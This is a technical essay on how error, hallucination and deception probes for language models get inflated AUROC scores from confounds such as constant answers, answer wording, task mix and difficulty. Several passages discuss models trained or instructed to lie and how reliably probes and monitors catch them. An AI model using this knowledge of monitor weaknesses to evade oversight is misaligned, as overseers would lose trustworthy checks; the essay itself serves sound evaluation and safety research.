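The first sum covers pairs from the same group, which always tie. For pairs from two different groups, scoring group $k$ higher ranks $w_k c_l$ pairs correctly, and scoring group $l$ higher ranks $w_l c_k$ correctly. $w_k c_l$ is larger exactly when group $k$ has the larger share of wrong answers. Ordering the groups by that share is therefore best for every pair of groups at once, so no other scoring can do better.

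Here is an invented test set of 200 questions with two wordings. The correct answer is "no" for half of the questions and "yes" for the other half, but it never varies within a wording:

| Wording | Truth | Emitted answer | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a dog?" | no | yes | 30 | 0 |
| "Is there a dog?" | no | no | 0 | 70 |
| "Can you see a dog?" | yes | yes | 0 | 90 |
| "Can you see a dog?" | yes | no | 10 | 0 |

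The first grouping is by the answer alone. The "yes" group has 30 wrong and 90 correct answers, and the "no" group has 10 wrong and 70 correct. This gives 40 × 160 = 6,400 pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. Pairs within a group are tied and count half, contributing 1,350 + 350 = 1,700. The "yes" group has the larger share of wrong answers, so ranking it higher puts another 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs in the right order. The attainable AUROC is 3,800/6,400, or 0.59, which looks harmless.

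Grouping the examples by both the model's answer and the question's wording gives four groups, each entirely wrong or entirely correct. A probe could therefore reach an AUROC of 1.0 on this balanced test set by combining the answer with the wording.

The error label here is the XOR of the wording and the answer, which a fitted baseline could easily miss. A logistic regression with one weight for each can't score above 0.75. A nonlinear probe could do better, and so could a linear probe if the activations already contained the XOR.

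A probe that scores above the attainable AUROC must be using something besides the input you grouped by. You can't tell from a lower score what the probe is using, because it may be using that input imperfectly, something else, or both.

The attainable AUROC is below 1.0 only if at least one group contains both wrong and correct answers. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues built such groups into their training and test data by pairing the same statement and reference passage with two patients' reports, one that agrees with the statement and one that contradicts it. One of the datasets in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) has no such groups, because every truthful reply comes from the model's default system prompt (its standing instructions) and every false reply comes from a prompt that gives the model an "anti-factual" persona. The system prompt alone is therefore enough for a perfect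 score.

Relabeling the data can lower the AUROC a probe can reach from the question and answer alone. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) appends "True" or "False" to each answer and trains the probe to predict whether that word is the right verdict. Correct and wrong answers are each split evenly between the two labels, so the question and answer alone predict the label only at chance. But the appended word also needs checking. If 80% of the answers were correct, "True" would usually be the right verdict, and a probe could reach an AUROC of 0.80 from the word alone.

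Very small groups make the calculation useless because it uses the test labels. If items were grouped by full question text, nearly every group would have one member, and the result would be close to 1.0 whatever the labels were. Even groups of two would give about 0.875 on random labels that mark half the answers wrong. It is better to use a few broad categories and report how many items each contains.

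### Compare with probabilities as well as verdicts

An obvious alternative to a probe is to ask the model whether its answer is right. Gulati and Wunder did this with three open-weight models on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Each model solved a problem and then judged its own solution with a YES or a NO. The researchers trained a probe on activations from the judging step and compared it with the model's probability of saying YES, written p(YES). To calculate this, they divided the probability on YES tokens by the total on YES and NO tokens. They also report how the bare verdict would have scored:

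| Model and dataset | Verdict | p(YES) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 |

For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the probe appears to beat the model's self-judgement by 0.276 if the baseline is the model's verdict. If the baseline is p(YES), the probe is 0.015 behind, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to +0.017, so there is no clear difference. The probe beats both baselines in the other five settings, but its lead is smaller over p(YES) (0.03 to 0.17) than over the verdict (0.18 to 0.34).

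The verdict scores so low because it has only two values, so many pairs of answers tie. If you treat NO as flagging an error, the earlier formula for an answer reader applies. TPR is now the share of wrong answers that get a NO, and FPR is the share of correct answers that get one. Writing TNR (the true negative rate) for 1 − FPR, the share of correct answers that get a YES, gives

$\text{AUROC} = \dfrac{1+\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{2} = \dfrac{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}}{2}$

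This is balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on wrong answers and accuracy on correct ones. A judge that approved every correct answer and caught one wrong answer in six would score about 0.58, close to the score for Qwen2.5's verdict. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, warns that such scores can mislead because a binary predictor has only one threshold, while AUROC normally summarizes performance over many.

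Probabilities break most of the ties between verdicts. On GSM8K, 1,260 of Qwen2.5's 1,319 values of p(YES) were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, but AUROC depends only on order, so the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 still helps rank the answers.

If you compute p(YES) yourself, it's worth checking which tokens you are counting. In Gemma 3's vocabulary, a careless search for tokens starting with "no" finds 765, including " November". Here, though, exact matching changed the AUROC by at most 0.0011 in any setting. Seeing only the 20 most likely tokens, which is typically all that commercial services reveal, also made little difference.

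The comparison still isn't entirely fair to p(YES), because the probes were trained on thousands of labeled answers and p(YES) used none. Gulati and Wunder suggest training the same classifier, on the same split, on p(YES) and other features available without the activations. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) shows how much a fitted baseline can shrink a probe's lead. Its probe, which predicts whether a model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics questions, beat a classifier based on word frequencies by 0.11 AUROC. A baseline fitted on the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, reached 0.727, and the probe beat it by only 0.033 (interval −0.074 to +0.141).

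Two predictors with similar AUROCs can still differ in practice. Gulati and Wunder found that, with review limited to 5% of Qwen2.5's GSM8K answers, the probe caught 40% of the errors and p(YES) caught 31%. If you plan to use a probe that way, it helps to compare the two at the share of answers you will actually review.

A model's probability of answering "yes" to the original question is a different quantity from its probability of approving its answer afterwards. Villuri and colleagues compared their probe with a version of the first, the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits. On a slice where the correct answer is always "no", a model that always picks the likelier answer is wrong exactly when "yes" is likelier than "no", so the probability of "yes" also has an AUROC of 1.0. You therefore can't tell from a tie between it and the probe whether either detects errors.

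### Why the usual safeguards miss the problem

If the correct answer to every question in a slice of the test data is "no", a probe that reads the model's answer will pass most routine machine learning tests on that slice, because the answer predicts the error label there.

Held-out questions don't help. "Yes" is wrong on the new questions too. A different dataset is no better if its correct answer is also always "no". In general, a score that carries over to new data isn't proof against shortcuts, which can carry over better than a probe does. When Gulati and Wunder trained on one math dataset and tested on the other, their seven surface features lost at most 0.030 AUROC, while the activation probes lost between 0.040 and 0.270. (The numerical precision of the models and the length limit on solutions also changed between datasets.)

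A bootstrap interval measures how much the score would vary with a different sample of questions. Every resample of an all-"no" slice is also all "no", so a probe that reads the model's answer perfectly gets an interval from 1.00 to 1.00. *PARALLAX* (2026), an audit of hallucination detectors, lists one score with that interval and still classifies it as an artifact after comparison with a text-only baseline.

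A shuffled-label test doesn't show whether a probe reads the model's errors or only its answer. You assign the error labels to random items, refit the probe, record its score, and repeat perhaps 1,000 times. The real score is statistically significant if it is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. *PredPsych*, a toolbox for psychology researchers, describes this as a way to test whether a classifier uses a real dependency in the data. A probe that reads the answer does use a real dependency, the link between answer and label. Shuffling destroys that link, so the shuffled scores center on 0.5 and the probe's real score of 1.0 easily passes the test.

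You can fix the test by shuffling labels only within groups that share the same value of the confound. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* shuffles its targets only among people of the same gender or from the same site, depending on the dataset. This preserves the confound's relationship with the target and breaks only the target's relationship with the brain images. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* does something similar with recordings of neurons. To control for reward, for example, the researchers shuffled labels separately within correct and incorrect trials.

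One baseline for an error probe comes from shuffling the error labels separately among the "yes" answers and among the "no" answers, in both the training and test data, and refitting the probe. If the true answer is "no" for every question in a slice, this shuffling changes nothing, because every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is correct. The shuffled runs then score as high as the real one, and the probe fails the test, as it should. In the earlier example, where the true answer was "no" for 900 of 1,000 questions, a probe refitted on shuffled labels could still learn to read the answer, so its scores would center near 0.90. The real probe would have to beat that instead of 0.5.

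### Other ways to predict errors

A probe can pass all of these checks for the emitted answer and still get its score from the question, by detecting which topics are harder. The table won't show this, because topics can differ in difficulty no matter how much the correct answers vary.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example involving the training cutoff, the date after which a model has no training data. Suppose a test set mixes easy questions about facts from before the cutoff with questions about later events. The model gets most of the first kind right and most of the second wrong, so a probe can score well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. To prevent this, the paper adds obscure pre-cutoff facts, which the model often gets wrong, and tests the probe on pre-cutoff questions alone. It also fits a baseline on the question's year,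 subject, length and keywords, a control that most probing studies omit, according to the paper.

Simple baselines can outperform error probes. Villuri and colleagues found that four measures of a logic problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted errors better than any probe on activations from before the model answered. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, two probes scored below a simple rule based on length in all 20 runs.

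A baseline or an attainable AUROC accounts only for the features you thought to include, and nobody can list everything that makes a question hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* avoids the need for a list by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, though those answers can still differ in length and style.

Beating the model's output probabilities doesn't show what a probe detects. The probe might do better because it also picks up the length of a solution. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that their probes may track the model's self-judgement instead of correctness. Controlling for length and confidence may not separate self-judgement from correctness. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, directions associated with the model's self-judgement still transferred between math problems and film trivia after the analysis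 adjusted for the answer's length and probability.

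## How often published scores are inflated

Nobody appears to have counted how many error-probe papers use test data in which the model's answer determines the error label. Existing audits of similar probes measure other faults, so they don't provide a rate for this one.

Counting inflated scores would require the table of correct and emitted answers for every slice with its own score, so reading abstracts is not enough. Estimating a rate would also require a clearly defined set of papers to sample from. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) offers a small-scale example from neuroscience, in studies that decode brain recordings. It audited the publications on a single dataset and found that one confound affected at least 18 of them. The better a confounded model seemed to perform, the more its score overstated its accuracy. The count of 18 is a minimum for one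 dataset and does not give a rate for the field.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* comes closest to studying this fault directly. It tests truth probes fitted only on truthful answers. In its main experiment, the system prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report that bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. In ally conversations, the true bit is therefore always the same as the prescribed answer. On a model that had learned to deceive every rival, a probe fitted only on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations, equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the true bit, though it had about twice as many training examples.

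For one prompt given to a Llama model, two probes scored perfectly on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The paper mentions published truth probes that scored about 0.37 on deceptive models, but its author didn't reproduce them, so nobody knows whether the same fault explains those scores.

The other audits cover different shortcuts. A probe can score well because wrong answers are worded differently from correct ones, because it detects which questions are hard, or because it reads the model's confidence. Each of these can happen when the correct answers vary, and removing one shortcut doesn't remove the others.

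### Wording of supplied answers

Many hallucination benchmarks come with true and false answers. In a practice called teacher forcing, researchers feed these answers to the model along with the question. The model doesn't generate its own answer, so there is none for a probe to read. But if another model wrote the false answers, they may differ from the true ones in length or style, and a probe can learn that difference.

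*PARALLAX* audits this problem by comparing 22 detection methods on six datasets using Llama-3.3-70B, then repeating a few of them on 11 other models. On HaluEval, one of four datasets that supply the answers, a method based on the average difference between activations for correct and hallucinated answers had an AUROC of 1.000. A text-similarity baseline with no access to activations reached 0.98. The researchers flag any method that scores within 0.05 of this baseline as a likely artifact.

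The method also passed a shuffled-label test, with an average score of 0.500. But the researchers shuffled only the test labels and didn't refit the probe. Any fixed set of scores has an expected AUROC of 0.5 against shuffled labels, so every detector passes this version of the test.

A second run of the researchers' own probe, DRIFT, is more convincing evidence of inflation. DRIFT, which uses changes in activations between upper layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. The higher score greatly overstates how well the probe detects the model's own errors.

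Some of the paper's other figures need more caution. DRIFT scores 0.96 on HaluEval and 0.55 on MedHallu, a medical dataset, in the main results, but 0.91 and 0.89 in the table of additional checks. The method that scored 1.000 on HaluEval also scored 1.000 on MedHallu, and the researchers again called the result an artifact. But the text baseline on MedHallu was only 0.71, so the 0.05 rule doesn't support that conclusion. The printed formula for the baseline also can't have produced the 0.98, because it measures the similarity between the false answer and the correct one, which gives both answers in a pair the same score.

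A separate audit supports the HaluEval result. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on six features of the answer text, including its word count and how often it contains negations or hedges. They did not give the classifier the question. It still reached an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval's question-answering pairs, where false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3. On MedHallu it reached 0.821.

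The problem was much smaller on some of the other benchmarks. Of the 14 that Namjoo and colleagues audited, BoolQ had an AUROC of 0.525 and PIQA 0.509. TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, was in between at 0.715, mostly because of negation. The correct response to a misconception is often a denial, so this isn't entirely a flaw in the dataset, but a probe that detects denials will still score above chance.

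The audit by Namjoo and colleagues also weakens one of the more encouraging results in *PARALLAX*. Only three of the paper's scores above 0.85 passed all of its checks, and all three were on HaluBench, which *PARALLAX* treats as free of supplied answers. Namjoo and colleagues found that 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 examples are copied verbatim from HaluEval, with their original labels. On those examples the six features reached 0.971. If the 500 examples in *PARALLAX* are a random sample, about two-thirds of them come from HaluEval, so the HaluBench scores may be inflated too.

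In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura studied probes for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers using documents it has been given. These probes are supposed to detect whether the documents support the answer. To test how much the probes depend on the documents, the researchers ran the model on the answer alone, on the question and answer, and on the question, documents and answer together. A probe in the answer-only condition still uses the model's activations, unlike the answer-only baseline described earlier.

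On PHANTOM, a set of financial questions with long documents, a probe given the full input had an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) of 0.97. Chance level for AUPRC is the share of positive examples, which here are hallucinated answers. A probe given only the answer achieved 80.6% of the full-input probe's margin over chance. If half the answers were hallucinated, the answer-only probe would have scored about 0.88.

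Magata and Shimomura consider this only partly an artifact, because the documents did add to the score. When they had Gemini-2.5-flash write false answers to match existing questions and documents, the answer-only probe came close to the full one. It did much worse on TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers. Wording may not explain all of the answer-only signal, because a model can sometimes recognize a false statement without seeing the question. But a probe that gets most of its score without the documents is a poor check on whether an answer agrees with them.

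Wording can also affect a detector's score through the labels, as with the keyword labels described earlier. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined detectors evaluated with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a word sequence two texts share. Researchers often label an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score against the answer key is below 0.3. A correct answer inside a long sentence can easily score below that, so a detector that responds to length can get credit for detecting errors.

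The researchers replaced these labels with judgements from GPT-4o-mini and rescored six detectors on two models and three datasets. None of the six is an error probe, because none learns from error labels. The largest drop was for perplexity on Mistral-7B's answers to one set of questions, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a 31% drop from the original score. The paper reports it as 45.9%, which is relative to the lower score. On average, all six detectors did worse for Mistral, while for Llama-3.1-8B three did worse and three did better.

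### Question type and difficulty

When a benchmark combines several tasks, a probe can score higher by recognizing the task. RAGTruth, another dataset of answers based on supplied documents, includes question answering, summarization and data-to-text writing, in which a model turns structured data into prose. The data-to-text responses contain hallucinations far more often than the others.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined a leading detector called ReDeEP, which uses attention and internal activations. Its published evaluation had combined all three tasks. Scoring each task separately gave these AUROCs:

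| Model | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summarization | All tasks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

For every model, the combined score is higher than the score on any single task. The increase comes from pairs of responses from different tasks, where a detector can rank a hallucinated data-to-text response above an accurate summary just by telling the tasks apart.

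The researchers then tested a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. On the Llama-2 7B test responses, this rule had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for ReDeEP's two versions. The 0.71 follows from the formula for an answer reader, with task type in place of the answer. Hallucinations appear in 82% of the data-to-text responses, 35% of the question-answering responses and 34% of the summaries, and the test set has equal numbers of each. Data-to-text therefore accounts for 54% of the hallucinated responses and 12% of the accurate ones, which gives (1 + 0.54 − 0.12)/2 = 0.71.

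Ordinary probes have the same problem. A logistic regression on Llama-2 7B's activations scored 0.80 overall but only 0.64 to 0.69 within tasks. Another probe could identify the data-to-text prompts perfectly, probably because they contain JSON, a distinctive data format. Dubanowska and colleagues don't blame RAGTruth, which had reported results for each task.

Reporting each task separately removes this shortcut, but splitting up a benchmark can also create constant-answer slices, such as AMBER's existence questions.

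Questions can also differ in difficulty within a task. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* (2025) proposes a way to estimate, without human labeling, how much of a detector's score comes from the question. It concludes that existing detectors rely heavily on question cues, which don't carry over well to new domains.

### Output confidence

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal the model's confidence can explain. The target was the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Carmichael computed the rank correlation between a linear probe's scores and this loss, then controlled for the model's highest probability for any token and the magnitude of the activation vector.

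For the smallest GPT-2 model, the controls reduced the correlation from 0.549 to 0.282. Across 13 models from six families, they removed an average of 57.7% of the original correlation, ranging from 21% to 76%. Controlling for output entropy as well reduced the GPT-2 correlation to 0.196.

I wouldn't discount an error probe's AUROC by 57.7%. When the model's most likely token is the one that comes next, the loss equals the negative log of the model's confidence, so some of the overlap is built into the target. A label that marks an answer right or wrong has no such built-in link to confidence. A share of a correlation also doesn't translate directly into a share of an AUROC.

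Confidence doesn't always explain a probe's performance. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with confidence on the half of each dataset where a model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, where 39% of those confident answers were wrong, probes had a median advantage of 0.18 or 0.30 AUROC, depending on how the researchers fitted them. TruthfulQA's wording could account for some of this advantage.

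### Near-perfect results on closer reading

When you read a near-perfect score, it helps to ask whether the correct answer varied, whether the model wrote the answers, and what the label describes. A result can be valid for its own label and still be weak evidence that the probe detects errors.

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports linear-probe AUROCs of 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval's question-answering pairs for three models of seven to eight billion parameters. The correct answer differs from question to question, so this isn't a constant-answer slice. But the benchmark supplies one true and one false answer for each prompt, and the probe is scored on telling them apart, not on detecting mistakes the models made themselves.

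The main concern is therefore the wording. Aiersilan doesn't report a text-only baseline, but results from the two benchmark audits give an idea of what one might score:

| Dataset | Six surface features | Text-similarity baseline | Aiersilan's linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.973 | 0.98 | 0.997–0.998 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 | 0.69 | 0.904–0.915 |

The columns use different samples and, for TruthfulQA, different sets of wrong answers, so small differences mean little. Aiersilan's test split has about 80 answers, which form about 1,600 pairs of one true and one false answer. The gap between 0.973 and 0.998 is about 40 of those pairs, so wording alone may explain most of the probes' performance on HaluEval. Their lead on TruthfulQA is much larger and harder to explain that way.

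One of Aiersilan's measurements also suggests a surface cue. The entropy of first-layer attention, which measures how widely the answer's last token spreads its attention, reached an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941 on HaluEval by itself. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer. But first-layer attention depends only on the tokens and their positions, because no earlier layer has combined them. Its entropy could reflect the answer's length or the words it shares with the passage, but hardly whether the passage supports the answer as a whole.

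That isn't enough to call the HaluEval score inflated as a measure of separating true from false supplied answers. Showing that would require running a text baseline on the same split, or matching the wording of the two kinds of answer and testing the probe again. But the paper doesn't support using 0.998 as an estimate of how well the probe would catch the model's own errors.

Aiersilan's probes also scored between 0.998 and 1.000 on a synthetic set of statements such as "The capital of France is Paris", where the false version names Berlin. Each pair differs by only one substantive word, which rules out most differences in style. But the dataset has 400 statements, and the paper describes only 78 facts with one true and one false statement each, which makes 156. The same facts apparently recur, and the paper doesn't mention keeping every copy of a fact on the same side of the train-test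 split. If the same facts appear on both sides, the probe could score well by memorizing them.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) reports near-perfect scores for a different label, which is whether the solution so far contains an inserted error. The researchers built 500 multi-step arithmetic problems and inserted a wrong intermediate result, such as a value that was one too high, into some of the worked solutions. The best AUROC for a linear probe on the model's activations was between 0.985 and 0.997 across five model variants.

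The numerical answers vary, so a constant correct answer can't explain these scores. But the researchers wrote the errors, and the label doesn't indicate whether the model's final answer is wrong. When they used the same probe to predict whether an inserted error would make the model fail a problem it could otherwise solve, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53.

The second result doesn't make the first one inflated. The probe detected inserted errors on problems it hadn't seen in training, and its AUROC stayed above 0.91 when Goel and colleagues trained it on four types of error and tested it on a fifth. They acknowledge that digits, units and length still differ between clean and altered solutions, so surface cues may contribute. Quoting 0.997 as the accuracy of a monitor for wrong answers would be the bigger mistake.

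The failure scores don't rule out useful information about failure in the activations. The researchers trained the probe to detect inserted errors and never fitted it to predict failure. They also had few failures to work with. Their 258 runs per model cover 86 problems, and a problem can count as a failure only if the model solves the clean version. The standard models solved 23% to 31% of the clean versions, which leaves at most about 27 possible failures each. With that few, a probe with no signal would typically score about 0.07 above or below 0.5, so a weak signal in any one model could easily go unnoticed.

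Deception probes can have a similar gap between the label and the behavior. *The Truth Was Never Gone* discusses probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions, which earlier work had reported at AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Their label records which instruction the model received, and the model may not have followed it. If the two instructions are equally common, the share of examples where this label matches whether the model lied is

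$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$

where each $d$ is how often the model lies under that instruction. If it lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive, the label is right about lying in 75% of cases. A probe could identify the instruction perfectly and still be a mediocre lie detector.

In the secret-bit game, the author tested whether instruction probes could pick out the actual lies among conversations that all had the deceptive instruction. Only two of the five test sets had enough examples of both lying and honesty to score, and their AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080.

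## Separating the answer from the error in a score and in the activations

AUROC compares wrong answers with correct ones in pairs. The model gave the same answer twice in some pairs and different answers in others. A probe that reads only the answer gives both members of a same-answer pair the same score, so scoring the two kinds of pair separately shows how much of an AUROC could have come from the answer, without refitting anything.

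### Splitting the pairs

Let $w$ be the share of pairs in which both answers are the same. The usual AUROC, pooled over all pairs, is then a weighted average:

$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}$

$A_{\text{same}}$ is the within-answer AUROC. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, where the truth was "no" for 900 of them, the model gave 200 wrong answers and 800 correct ones. That makes 160,000 pairs:

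| Wrong answer | Correct answer | Pairs | Answer reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 14,400 | ties |
| no | no | 14,400 | ties |
| yes | no | 129,600 | ranks correctly |
| no | yes | 1,600 | ranks wrongly |

An answer reader scores 0.5 on the 28,800 same-answer pairs (18% of the total) and 0.988 on the other 131,200. The weighted average is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90, which matches the score we found before.

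A probe that matches the answer-only baseline on the different-answer pairs and scores 0.61 on the same-answer pairs has a pooled AUROC of 0.92. So a pooled lead of only 0.02 over the baseline can correspond to a lead of 0.11 on the same-answer pairs, where the answer is no help.

If the truth is "no" for every question, there are no same-answer pairs, and the within-answer AUROC doesn't exist.

The same formula works for questions, with $w$ as the share of pairs in which both responses answer the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, applied it to five models on competition math and graduate-level science. Their main score was the gap between the logits of the most likely and the twentieth most likely token, averaged over the response. They did not test a trained probe.

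On average, this score had an AUROC of 0.801 on pairs of answers to different questions but only 0.583 on pairs from the same question. The AUROC was higher on different-question pairs in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and certainty measure. The pooled AUROC was 0.799 because 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions, so it didn't show how poorly the score ranked answers to the same question.

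The imbalance is even greater for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two coding tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 but is at chance within each task. Over 80,036 runs, a similar predictor reached 0.945 without using any information from the run it was scoring.

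The difference matters if you want to act on the score. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping runs early was worthwhile only when a monitor's within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

Many test sets have only one response per question, so they contain no same-question pairs. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that question difficulty alone could then produce any reported AUROC, and that the only remedy is to test whether a predictor adds anything to a question-only baseline. Splitting by answer is easier because a yes/no test set has only two possible answers, so it usually contains many same-answer pairs if the correct answer varies across questions.

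You can't hold both the question and the answer fixed when comparing correct and wrong responses, because a correct and a wrong answer to the same question must be different answers. Comparing responses to the same question rules out difficulty as the explanation for a probe's score but not answer reading, and comparing responses with the same answer does the reverse.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) found a related problem in runs by several models on the same software issues. A measure of issue difficulty had a pooled AUROC of 0.92, far above the 0.62 to 0.63 of predictors that used the record of the run. Comparing runs on the same issue removed the advantage of knowing the difficulty, but then the model's identity became a shortcut. It alone gave a within-issue AUROC of 0.72, while the predictors that used the record scored 0.60 to 0.61.

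### What a within-answer score measures

Among questions where the model gave the same answer, the error label depends only on the correct answer. For example, a "yes" is wrong when the correct answer is "no". A within-answer AUROC therefore measures how well the probe separates questions by their correct answers.

This can give too high a score to a probe that reads the truth and ignores what the model says. Suppose a probe outputs high values for questions whose true answer is "no". It will score 1.0 among the model's "yes" answers and 0.0 among the model's "no" answers. In the 1,000-question example, each answer supplies 14,400 pairs, so the combined score is 0.5.

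But in the earlier example where the truths were evenly split and the model leaned toward "yes", the "yes" answers supply 95,000 pairs and the "no" answers only 7,500, so the same probe would have a combined within-answer AUROC of 0.93. It is safer to report a score for each answer, as Wang, Jin and colleagues did for their attention-based detector on POPE.

A high score for both answers is much better evidence, though the probe could still be using the question to get it. In the earlier test set with two wordings, for example, a probe that combines the wording with the model's answer would score 1.0 for both answers.

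Difficulty can also raise both scores. A model might get 40% of 500 hard questions wrong and all of 500 easy ones right, with the true answers split evenly between "yes" and "no" in both sets. Of its 500 "yes" answers, 100 would be wrong, all on hard questions. The 400 correct ones would include 150 on hard questions and 250 on easy ones. A probe that only detects hard questions would score a wrong answer above a correct one in 250 of every 400 comparisons and tie in the other 150, for a within-answer AUROC of 0.81. The "no" answers give the same result. Baselines built from question features should therefore be scored within answers too.

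### Decoding the answer and the truth separately

Another approach is to compare the two numbers that, as described earlier, probes can read from a model's activations during addition: the one it is about to write and the correct sum. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan trained a separate probe for each and flagged an error when the two readings disagreed:

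$\hat{e} = 1 \text{ if } \hat{a} \neq \hat{g}, \text{ otherwise } 0$

They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model that writes numbers one digit at a time, at the equals sign of three-digit additions. The probes read only the hundreds digit, which was wrong in all but one of the 3,329 mistakes the model made on about 320,000 sums.

The dataset had 800 sums, balanced across the digit the model wrote and between right and wrong answers. In the last few layers, the best probes predicted the digit the model wrote with about 92% accuracy and the correct digit with more than 90%. Most of the error detectors were more than 90% accurate, and some approached 95%. Always guessing the same label would be 50% accurate.

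Logistic regression with a separate set of weights for each digit worked well, and so did a "circular" probe, which projects the activations onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, as on a clock face. A linear probe that predicted the digit as a single number along one direction and then rounded it failed, but that doesn't mean the digits have no linear code.

A probe for the correct sum might do the addition itself. To check, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan looked at layer 5, where probes could read each digit of the two input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes could not read the correct sum accurately until much later layers, which suggests that they weren't just adding the inputs. The researchers think it more likely that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the correct sum than that the model has a clean representation of it.

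With the same two-example prompt, the model got 98.6% of additions right. In 1,000 ordinary additions, a detector that is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would catch about 13 of the 14 errors and raise about 49 false alarms.

A single probe is sometimes more accurate than two decoders. On reasoning written in ordinary prose, a neural network trained directly on the error label was 72% accurate, compared with 70% for two separate networks and 61% for two circular probes. But two decoders let you check each reading separately. On the prose reasoning, the network that read the correct digit was the weaker one, with 69% accuracy compared with 85% for the network that read the model's digit.

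The truth decoder's training data has to include the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Otherwise the decoder may learn to read the model's answer, like the truth probes fitted only on truthful answers, and the two decoders would then agree even when the model is wrong.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) trained probes for the correct letter of multiple-choice questions on activations from ordinary prompts, then ran them on prompts in which a supposed physician recommended a wrong answer. The probes confidently predicted the wrong letter. The paper concludes that the hint erased the correct answer from the activations. But the probes may have been reading the model's preferred answer rather than the correct one, which could also explain the result. Distinguishing these explanations would require a decoder fitted on both correct and incorrect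 answers, as in the arithmetic study.

### Why two linear codes aren't enough

As explained earlier, a linear probe can't detect errors from *a* and *g* alone when *g* varies. Some algebra shows how it would score. Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and suppose the activations contain one direction for the emitted answer *a* and one for the ground truth *g*. Any linear probe then produces a score of the form $c + \alpha a + \beta g$:

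| Emitted answer | Ground truth | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | correct | $c + \alpha + \beta$ |
| no | no | correct | $c - \alpha - \beta$ |
| yes | no | wrong | $c + \alpha - \beta$ |
| no | yes | wrong | $c - \alpha + \beta$ |

The two correct rows average $c$, as do the two wrong rows, so no choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can put both wrong rows above both correct ones. If all four rows are equally common, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any weights.

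If the truth is always "no", only the second and third rows remain, and any positive $\alpha$ separates them perfectly.

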